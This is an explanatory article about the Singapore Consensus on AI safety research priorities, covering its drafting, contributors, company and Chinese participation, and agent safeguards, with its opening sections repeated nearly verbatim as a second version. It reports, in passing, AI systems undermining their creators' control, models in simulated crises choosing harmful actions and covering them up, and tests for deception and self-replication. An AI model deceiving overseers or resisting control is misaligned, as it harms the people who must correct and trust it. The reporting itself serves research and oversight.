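# Who Contributed to the Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research

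## How the Singapore Consensus was written and what it means to be named in it

The Singapore Consensus is a list of open problems in AI safety research that the government of Singapore published on 8 May 2025. It came out of a one-day meeting of more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Many such lists already existed, but this one was unusual because people from OpenAI, Tsinghua University and the UK's AI safety institute all had the chance to correct the same draft.

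*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the problems into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing how much a model helps someone planning a cyberattack. Development means building systems that behave as intended, which involves specifying the behaviour, designing a system to match and checking that it does. Control covers the period after release, when people have to monitor systems, step in when they misbehave and prepare society for accidents and misuse.

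The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, mostly on general-purpose AI (systems that can take on many different tasks), and leaves out policy research. It does not propose that governments license models, slow their development or sign a treaty, so people who want all three and people who want none could both accept it. It also states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

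The Singapore Consensus bases its argument for cooperation on what it calls areas of mutual interest, meaning safety research that rivals gain from sharing even while they compete. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but share information on aviation safety. It suggests that rivals in AI could similarly cooperate on risk thresholds, verification mechanisms and records of serious incidents.

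### From existing agendas to a published text

The drafters worked mainly from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Yoshua Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. They also drew on at least 13 existing agendas and surveys. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI safety institute and the US standards agency NIST had each written one, and most of the rest are research papers. The three companies had therefore supplied some of the source material before any of their employees commented on the draft.

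From this material an Expert Planning Committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft, which went to all the participants for comment.

The meeting, the second Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), took place on Saturday 26 April 2025. SCAI lists the organiser as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, mentioned that Singapore was also hosting some 8,500 people for the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. That probably helps to explain why so many well-known researchers attended. The minister asked them to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

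The timetable that SCAI (2025) published allows a rough estimate of how much the participants could co-create in a day. After a keynote by Bengio, there were 90 minutes on development, 90 on risk assessment, 60 on control and 60 for breakout groups, or five hours in total. If none of that time went to presentations and 100 people shared it equally, each would have had three minutes to speak.

Much of the correcting must therefore have happened in writing. Song and colleagues describe several rounds of updates based on written and in-person comments, but they do not say how many rounds came after the meeting. The main text runs to nearly 30 pages and was published only 12 days after the meeting. Most likely, a small group wrote it and received comments from a much larger group. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a notice from the country's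 AI safety institute, calls the published result a living document that is still open to comments.

### The committee and the writing coordinators

The eight committee members did most of the writing. Three worked in the United States, two in China, two in Canada and one in Singapore.

Bengio is the best known. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, where he founded the Mila institute, and he won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. He worries about agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, an account of a separate gathering in the city, reports that he warned of machines learning to oppose the people trying to control them but saw some hope in AI that does not act as an agent. He calls his version "Scientist AI", which *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes as a system meant to make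 predictions about the world without having goals of its own. The Consensus also includes the idea in its discussion of control. A Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety rule, and would block the action if the risk was too high.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues instead that people cannot write down exactly what they want, so a machine that single-mindedly pursues a written objective will sooner or later do something terrible. He proposes a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and has to learn it. This approach, known as "assistance games", appears in the development area of the Consensus. His Berkeley colleague Dawn Song comes from computer security, where people normally assume that somebody will attack the system.

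Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who moved into machine learning. He also leads the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Davies (2025) reported that Tegmark hoped governments would treat AI like biotechnology, with national safety standards and trials that products must pass. The Consensus includes none of these proposals because its drafters had ruled out policy.

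Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher at Mila, works on responsible AI development and ecological uses of AI. Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studies the theory of programming languages and of verification, which means proving that software does what it should. He is less known than the others for public statements about AI risk.

The two members from China both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan is the committee's only public policy scholar. Davies's article quotes him calling the document "a promising sign" of a shared commitment to safer AI. (A pull quote in the same article credits Xue with a remark about rival governments not wanting "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries, but the body of the article attributes it to Tegmark.) Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist, has signed a blunter statement, as has Bengio. It is reproduced in *Bringing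 together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and says that some of today's AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The committee was geographically broad but much less varied in outlook. Six of its eight members (Bengio, Russell, Song, Maharaj, Xue and Zhang) had already co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* that warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. That paper is also one of the 13 agendas behind the draft. Tegmark was already worried about such risks. No member was known for thinking the dangers overblown, so the committee's agreement on a draft is weak evidence of agreement across the field. The comments from the other hundred or so people matter more for judging that.

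Five writing coordinators handled the text and incorporated everyone's comments. Tegmark, of MIT, was the only one who also sat on the committee. Sören Mindermann of Mila also worked on the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the *Science* paper. Stephen Casper of MIT studies how well safeguards survive when somebody deliberately modifies a model, which he presented at the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* as a top safety priority. Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred were officials at IMDA, a Singapore government agency. None of the five worked in China, though Xue and Zhang commented on the draft as committee members.

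### What a name commits a person to

The Consensus has contributors but no signatories. According to a sentence below the names of the committee and the coordinators, contributors express their views "in their individual capacities", and these do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations. Listing an OpenAI researcher or a government official therefore does not commit OpenAI or the official's government.

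Being named in the Singapore Consensus means that a person took part and had an opportunity to object, but not necessarily that they agree with everything in it. The Consensus describes the people it lists as conference participants who contributed to the process, and its text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". It does not report a vote or a final round of approval, or show who asked for which change. Nobody endorsed its text in the way that company heads and researchers endorsed a statement it cites from the Center for AI Safety. They signed a single sentence, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

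Page 24, which deals with whether AI systems have goals of their own, is a good example. Dan Hendrycks, listed as a contributor from Elon Musk's company xAI, co-wrote a 2025 paper reporting that language models have surprisingly coherent systems of values. Casper co-wrote a paper the same year which found that the values a test detects can change with trivial details of how the test is set up. The two results point to different conclusions. The Consensus cites both for a single sentence, which says that the behaviour of AI systems is "sometimes but not always consistent with coherent principles". It concludes that researchers need better definitions and measurements of goals. Hendrycks and Casper could both agree to that without changing their views.

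The coordinators used the same method on harder questions. Song and colleagues state outright that experts disagree about loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. They quote the International AI Safety Report, which says that some experts find such an outcome implausible within the next several years and others find it likely. They respond by calling for better ways to assess the risk. They also do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's.

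The agreement is about which questions deserve work, which is fairly easy to agree on. Despite the word "priorities" in the title, the 2025 text does not rank the problems, so a researcher who thinks one item is a waste of time loses nothing by letting it stand. I think the agreement is still meaningful, because a text that includes methods for controlling superhuman AI could easily have driven some participants away.

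## How the Singapore Consensus was written and what it means to be named in it

The Singapore Consensus is a list of open problems in AI safety research, which the government of Singapore published on 8 May 2025. It came out of a one-day meeting of more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Many people had written such lists before, but this one was unusual because people from OpenAI, Tsinghua University and the UK's AI safety institute all had the chance to correct the same draft.

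*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sorts the problems into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and severe a harm is, for instance by testing how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack. Development means building systems that behave as intended, which involves specifying the behaviour, designing a system to match and checking that it does. Control covers the period after release, when people have to monitor systems, step in when they misbehave and prepare society for accidents and misuse.

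The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, mostly on general-purpose AI (systems that can take on many different tasks), and leaves out policy research. It does not propose that governments license models, slow their development or sign a treaty, so people who want all three measures and people who want none could both accept it. It also states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

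The Singapore Consensus bases its case for cooperation on what it calls areas of mutual interest, meaning safety research that rivals gain from sharing even while they compete. Its example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but still share information on aviation safety. It suggests the same could hold in AI for risk thresholds, verification mechanisms and records of serious incidents.

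### From existing agendas to a published text

The drafters' main source was the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. They also drew on at least 13 existing agendas and surveys. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each written one, so the big American developers had contributed some material before any of their employees commented on the draft. Two more came from government bodies, the UK AI safety institute and the US standards agency NIST, and most of the rest are research papers.

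From this material an Expert Planning Committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft, which went to all the participants for comment.

The meeting took place on Saturday 26 April 2025, as the second Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). SCAI lists the organiser as the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) mentioned that Singapore was also hosting some 8,500 people for the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. That probably helps to explain why so many well-known researchers attended. The minister asked them to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

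The timetable that SCAI (2025) published allows a rough estimate of how much participants could co-create in a day. After a keynote by Bengio, there were 90 minutes on development, 90 on risk assessment, 60 on control and 60 of breakout groups. Divided equally among 100 people, those five hours come to three minutes each, assuming no time was spent on presentations.

Much of the correcting must therefore have happened in writing. Song and colleagues describe several rounds of updates based on written and in-person comments, though they do not say how many rounds came after the meeting. The paper was published only 12 days after the meeting, and its main text runs to nearly 30 pages. Most likely, a small group wrote the text and a much larger group commented on it. The process formally remained open after publication. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*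 (2025), a notice from the country's AI safety institute, describes the result as a living document on which views are still welcome.

### The committee and the writing coordinators

The eight committee members probably did most of the writing. Three worked in the United States, two in China, two in Canada and one in Singapore.

Bengio, the best known, is a professor at the Université de Montréal, where he founded the Mila institute. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. He worries about agents, systems that pursue goals on their own. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, an account of a separate gathering in the city, he warned of machines that learn to oppose the people trying to control them, and expressed some hope for AI that does not act as an agent. He calls his version "Scientist AI". *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes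 the aim as a system that makes predictions about the world but has no goals for it. The Consensus also includes the idea in its discussion of control. A Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety rule, and would block the action if the risk was too high.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues that a machine that single-mindedly pursues a written objective is dangerous because people cannot write down exactly what they want. He proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. This approach, known as "assistance games", appears in the development area of the Consensus. His Berkeley colleague Dawn Song comes from computer security, where researchers normally assume that somebody will attack the system.

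Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who moved into machine learning. He also leads the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Tegmark hoped governments would treat AI like biotechnology, with national safety standards and trials that products must pass. The Consensus includes none of these proposals because its drafters had ruled out policy.

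Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher at Mila, works on responsible AI development and on ecological uses of AI. Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studies the theory of programming languages and of verification, which means proving that software does what it should. He is less known than the others for public statements about AI risk.

The two members from China both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan is the committee's only public policy scholar. Davies quotes him calling the document "a promising sign" of a shared commitment to safer AI. (A pull quote in the same article credits Xue with a remark about rival governments not wanting "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries, but the body of the article credits it to Tegmark.) Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist, has been blunter. He and Bengio signed a statement that some of today's AI systems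 already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reproduces the statement.

The committee was geographically diverse but much less diverse in outlook. Six of its eight members (Bengio, Russell, Song, Maharaj, Xue and Zhang) had already co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), which warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Tegmark already shared these concerns. The *Science* paper is also one of the 13 agendas behind the draft. Nobody on the committee was known for thinking the dangers overblown, so its agreement on a draft is weak evidence of agreement across the field. The comments from the other hundred or so people are a better guide to the field's views.

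Five writing coordinators handled the text and incorporated everyone's comments. Tegmark, of MIT, was the only coordinator who also served on the committee. Sören Mindermann of Mila also worked on the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the *Science* paper. Stephen Casper of MIT studies how well safeguards survive when someone deliberately modifies a model, a problem he presented at the Singapore workshop as a top safety priority. Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred were IMDA officials. None of the five worked in China, though Xue and Zhang commented on the draft as committee members.

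### What a name commits a person to

The Consensus lists contributors rather than signatories. According to a note below the names of the committee and the coordinators, contributors express their views "in their individual capacities", and these views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Naming an OpenAI researcher or a government official therefore does not commit OpenAI or the official's government to the document's contents.

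The people named in the Singapore Consensus took part and had an opportunity to object, but being named does not mean that they agree with every page. Song and colleagues describe them as conference participants who contributed to the process, and the text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They do not report a vote or a final round of approval, or show who asked for which change. The Consensus had no step in which individuals endorsed the text by signing it, unlike the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that Song and colleagues cite. Company heads and researchers signed that statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

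Page 24, on whether AI systems have goals of their own, is a good example. Dan Hendrycks, who is listed as a contributor affiliated with Elon Musk's company xAI, co-wrote a 2025 paper reporting that language models have surprisingly coherent systems of values. Casper co-wrote a paper the same year which found that the values a test detects can change with simple details of the test's design. The Consensus cites both of these conflicting results in support of a single sentence, which says that the behaviour of AI systems is "sometimes but not always consistent with coherent principles". It concludes that researchers need better definitions and measurements of goals, which Hendrycks and Casper could both accept without changing their views.

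The Singapore Consensus states that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, which records that some experts consider this outcome implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. In response, the Consensus calls for better ways to assess the risk. It does not claim that its definitions of terms are better than anyone else's.

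So the agreement is about which questions deserve work, which is fairly easy to agree on. Despite the word "priorities" in its title, the 2025 text does not rank the problems, and a researcher who thinks one item is a waste of time has little reason to object to it. IMDA representatives went further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, writing that the Consensus reflects the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". Attending and having a chance to comment do not quite show that the participants shared those priorities.

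### Three lists of names

Anyone who wants to count the contributors also has to choose a list, because there are three and they differ.

The PDF has 119 entries: eight committee members, five coordinators and 106 individual contributors. All five coordinators appear again among the 106, and Tegmark is also on the committee, so the entries name 113 different people. The participants page of SCAI (2025) has 111 entries. The shortest list is on arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, and it presents contributors as authors. It is ordered by surname instead of first name, so the same document is cited as Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025). There are two versions of this author list, and the earlier one is preserved in a copy of the paper dated 25 June 2025.

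| List | Entries | Different people | Includes Johannes Heidecke (OpenAI)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, PDF | 119 | 113 | Yes |
| SCAI, participants page | 111 | At most 111 | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, earlier author list | 85 | 84 | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, later author list | 88 | 86 | Yes |

Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems at the time, is named in the PDF and on the participants page. His name appeared only in the later version of the arXiv author list, where it was added at the same time as that of William Tjhi of AI Singapore. This change to the listing doesn't mean Heidecke joined late.

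Erik Jones of Anthropic and Elizabeth Hilbert of Meta are named in the PDF but not in either version of the author list. Davies reported that representatives of both companies were at the meeting, but Jones and Hilbert were the only people from their companies in the PDF, so a reader who saw only the author list would conclude that neither company had anyone there.

Jones and Hilbert are among 27 people named in the PDF but missing from the later author list (treating the PDF's Anu Sinha and the author list's Aradhana Sinha, plausibly, as one person). Neither list comes with an explanation, but disagreement by Jones and Hilbert or their employers is a poor guess, because the 27 also include Singapore officials, who are unlikely to have objected to their own country's document. Andrea Phua and Ruimin He worked for the ministry that supported the meeting, and Ong Chen Hui worked for the agency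 that organised it. At least five of the 27 contributed the following year to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), and one of those, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, sat on its Steering Committee.

The author list also seems to contain clerical errors. Wan Sie Lee appears twice, the second time as "Wan Lee Sie", and the later version also lists Vanessa Wilfred twice. A name could be missing because of an employer's publication rules or an unanswered email just as easily as because the person changed their mind. The PDF's 113 is the figure to use for how many people took part.

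## Company researchers: American developers in 2025, Chinese firms from 2026

The 2025 PDF names 113 people, 11 of them from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. All 11 are listed under American companies or their subsidiaries. The 2026 edition also names staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and is the first to include large developers from both the United States and China.

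### The eleven names of 2025

Song and colleagues list four people from Google DeepMind (Anu Sinha, Dennis Duan, Jong Lee and Noah Goodman), two from OpenAI (Johannes Heidecke and Adam Kalai) and two from Microsoft Research (Besmira Nushi and Vidhisha Balachandran). They also list one person each from Anthropic (Erik Jones), Meta (Elizabeth Hilbert) and xAI (Dan Hendrycks).

The PDF gives employers but no job titles, though SCAI lists Kalai as a research scientist. As head of safety systems, Heidecke was senior enough to know how OpenAI's safeguards worked in practice, but he did not run the company. OpenAI's leadership can overrule even its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, recommends removing that power.

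The most senior person linking the company to the Consensus was Zico Kolter, who had been on OpenAI's board since 2024 and chaired its safety and security committee. The PDF lists him under Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor, so counting contributors by employer leaves him out of OpenAI's total.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and became xAI's safety adviser when the company launched in 2023. The 2025 edition lists him under xAI and the 2026 edition under the Center. Neither explains the change. He held both roles in 2025, so the new listing doesn't show that he had stopped advising xAI. Although an outside adviser, he was the only person listed under xAI in 2025, and the 2026 edition lists no one under the company. xAI may have had few other people to send, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful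 safety team there.

Some smaller companies also took part in 2025, including Resaro and PRISM Eval, whose business is testing AI systems. Both have a commercial interest in a text that recommends more testing.

### Influence without attending

The companies influenced the text more than one would expect from 11 names. The drafters used agendas by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as one whose first author was Hendrycks. Song and colleagues name no agenda from Meta or Microsoft, so those two companies depended more on what their employees said at the meeting or wrote in comments on the draft.

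The chapter on risk assessment also cites company policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, alongside European Union law, as evidence that important decisions about releasing models already depend on assessments of their risks.

By 2026 the drafters were relying on the companies for news as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* begins its chapter on risk assessment with developments since the first meeting, and outsiders know about some of these mainly because a developer disclosed them. Anthropic reported that somebody had misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. Several developers reported that their tests could no longer rule out a "high" risk of their models helping someone make a biological weapon. The drafters responded by asking for harder tests of cyber capabilities and for more uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.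 The companies that test and publish the most therefore have a good deal of influence over what everyone else studies. An equally dangerous model could have no effect on the drafters' requests if its developer neither tested it nor published anything about it.

The American companies also gained something close to a representative in 2026, when Chris Meserole joined the 14-member Steering Committee, which commented on the draft along with the participants. Meserole, an ordinary contributor in 2025, heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole was the only committee member from an industry body, so the Chinese companies had no equivalent.

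### The Chinese companies that joined in 2026

Chinese participants in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes. Nobody on the list worked for a large Chinese developer.

| Company | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 people | Listed |
| OpenAI | 2 people | Listed |
| Microsoft | 2 people | Listed |
| Anthropic | 1 person | Listed |
| Meta | 1 person | Listed |
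| xAI | 1 person (Hendrycks) | Not listed |
| Alibaba | Not listed | Listed |
| Ant Group | Not listed | Listed |
| ByteDance | Not listed | Listed |
| Huawei | Not listed | Listed |
| RealAI | Not listed | Listed |
| G42 | Not listed | Listed |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed |
| Moonshot AI | Not listed | Not listed |

Alibaba makes the Qwen large AI models. ByteDance owns TikTok, Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay, and Huawei makes telecoms equipment and chips. These three also build large AI models. RealAI is a smaller Beijing company that sells AI security products, and G42 is based in Abu Dhabi.

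Neither edition explains why the Chinese companies came in 2026 but not in 2025. They may have declined an invitation in 2025, or Singapore may not have invited them.

The absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, from the list of contributors matters because both release models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that some unnamed developers are about to release such models with biological capabilities similar to those that worry the leading companies. Users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot recall a model once people have copies. The contributors did include a company with experience of this problem, Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many Qwen models.

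### What companies supplied on AI agents

A companion report to the 2026 edition covers the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires, and describes what companies already do about each. The drafters collected these practices from published research, product documentation and company safety frameworks, and participants then commented on the text.

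DeepSeek has no contributor, but the companion report describes the platform the company uses to run agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do. Similarly, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can edit files only in the folder where it is working.

Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbid them from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process, because this would trap the user. OpenAI had argued in a 2023 paper that agents should be unable to stop a user from shutting them down. The companion report cites the two documents as evidence that developers are converging on the same requirement.

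Much of the American material was originally written for the US government. On 9 March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each answered its request for information about the security of agents, and the companion report cites all four answers. Anthropic, which sells agents, acknowledged in its answer that people who see too many requests for approval start to approve them without looking, so this common safeguard gets weaker the more often an agent uses it.

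In one case, companies from the two countries also wrote a document together. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta drafted a framework for deciding what an agent may do on a user's behalf and how it may pass that authority to another agent. Joint drafting is better evidence of cooperation than an American and a Chinese policy that happen to agree.

Commercial interest probably explains much of the convergence. Customers do not want an agent that leaks their data or deletes their files, and Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud and Tencent Cloud all include some of these controls in their services. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and catalogues the controls without testing how well they work. It also leaves out agents that work as engineered but in effect pursue goals nobody intended. Bengio and Russell worry about that danger in particular, and a sandbox designed for buggy or hacked software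 may not contain such agents.

### Does sending a researcher cost a company anything?

A sceptic could object that taking part required little of companies. The 2025 meeting lasted one day and the contributors spoke only for themselves, so a company could get its name into a document about safety without promising anything.

Davies reported Tegmark's answer that the companies wanted to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". This reasonably explains why competitors would cooperate on safety research. It is a much weaker reply to the sceptic, because it implies that companies give up little by sharing, so one that plans to change nothing has about as much reason to attend as one that is seriously worried.

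American companies took some legal risk by taking part. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with the organisations on it. A month later Juntao Dai, a researcher from the academy, took part in the Singapore meeting. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI and the listing is sure to discourage such contact. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and in 2026 its staff appear as contributors alongside people from five American developers.

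Still, this is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, and the companies' earlier safety promises are a better test of what they will give up. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about the results. Another four joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 12 included all six American developers named in the 2025 Consensus, but no Chinese company.

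The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not fulfilled their commitments when AI Frontiers reviewed them in 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published safety framework, and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

China also has its own version of the Seoul commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed it in December 2024. A slightly expanded version followed in July 2025, without DeepSeek among the signatories. China Daily reported that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report highlighted the 17 companies' commitments. Signing commitments is easier than keeping them, but the Chinese companies also have to follow binding rules at home. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation, so a company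 without a published framework may still have some controls in place.

The American companies published their policies, but several later weakened or dropped the most expensive part, the commitment to pause development. METR found in December 2025 that eight of the 12 policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had conditions for halting the development of a model. The Future of Life Institute, which does not grade Microsoft, reported that by July 2026 the other four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Having people at both Singapore meetings did not stop the four companies from doing so.

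Tegmark's institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for binding rules, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary ones fail. The seven reviewers include Russell, Maharaj and Yi Zeng, who all contributed to the 2025 Consensus. The index's grades are judgements, but anyone can check whether a company has changed a pledge by comparing the old and new wording.

The grades offer a little more support for a link between attendance and safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had people in both editions, received the four highest grades, from C+ down to D+. DeepSeek and xAI, which had nobody in 2026, both failed. Sending a researcher to Singapore is unlikely to have caused the difference. A company with a large safety team has more people to send, and the index gives credit for publishing information, which outward-looking companies tend to do anyway. A company can also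 take part with very little to show on safety, as Alibaba Cloud did, with a grade of D-.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Without a way to verify compliance, each company can keep making this conditional promise without having to act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for research on hardware that would let a company prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets, which could eventually make such promises more credible.

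Companies could show they want this research by paying for it or by letting outsiders test it on their systems. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, asked them to be open about their systems' capabilities and safeguards. She also welcomed offers to fund research projects the Consensus prioritises, but did not name the funders. If any of them are frontier developers, their funding would be much better evidence of commitment than a researcher's name on the list.

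## The Chinese scientists and the institutions behind them

Song and colleagues list 13 people from Chinese universities and research institutes among the 113 contributors to the 2025 consensus. Eight of them worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua sat on the drafting committee. The six others listed from Tsinghua were Ting Dong, Minlie Huang, Xiaojian Li, Jingyu Wang, Rongwu Xu and Wei Xu. Jingren Wang and Chaochao Lu, whom SCAI lists as "Lead of Safe AI", came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. Yi Zeng and Jinyu Fan came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Juntao Dai from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

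Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, was a panellist in the session on risk assessment and joined the discussion of the conference report, according to the university's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Tsinghua did not report what Dong argued or whether anyone changed the text in response, but as a panellist Dong probably had a better chance of being heard than most attendees.

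Two more contributors, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that Tse founded and runs. It explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners through an English newsletter and an annual report, and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, held each July in Shanghai. It also does technical work. Its *Special Edition* (2025) describes a framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing severe risks. An accompanying technical report covers tests of 18 leading models for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks.

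Much of the English-language reporting on AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, which has an interest in showing that the field there is serious. But it also publishes unfavorable findings. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Some of the Tsinghua group study the same dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises a paper that Wei Xu co-wrote, which put 12 leading language models in charge of decisions in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. In 14,400 runs, many of the models chose harmful actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

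### Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yi Zeng

Xue studies how governments deal with new technology and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's advisory body when it published ethical norms in 2021, which included a call to keep AI always under human control.

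At the end of April 2026 Xue joined a discussion on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. Three of the four invited experts (Xue, Zeng and Max Tegmark) had contributed to the 2025 Consensus. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue called the international response so far "not enough and not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, geopolitics, and governments moving more slowly than the technology. He then argued, much as the Consensus does, that China and the United States had "mutual interests" in safety research, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

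Three months later he gave an interview to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He named loss of control as the most concerning AI risk, ahead of misuse and wider damage to society. He said that if AI began to improve itself without human engineers, nobody could know how capable it might become, and that this stage "must be avoided". He also praised Xi Jinping's "vision and foresight" and saw little reason to expect more from the United States at present.

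Xue had stressed cooperation when addressing Americans and Chinese leadership when addressing a Chinese audience. But he wrote about the danger at least as bluntly in the party's newspaper as he had spoken about it in Washington, which is decent evidence that he means it and is not just telling foreign safety researchers what they want to hear.

Zhang worked at Microsoft and was president of the Chinese search company Baidu before founding Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is very optimistic about AI. In an interview that the World Internet Conference (2026) reported in March, he predicted that in about ten years people might work two days a week for the same pay or more.

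In April he signed a declaration in London with a much darker forecast. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration predicted that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now, and that biological misuse would soon follow. The two forecasts are compatible, since both assume that AI will soon be extremely capable.

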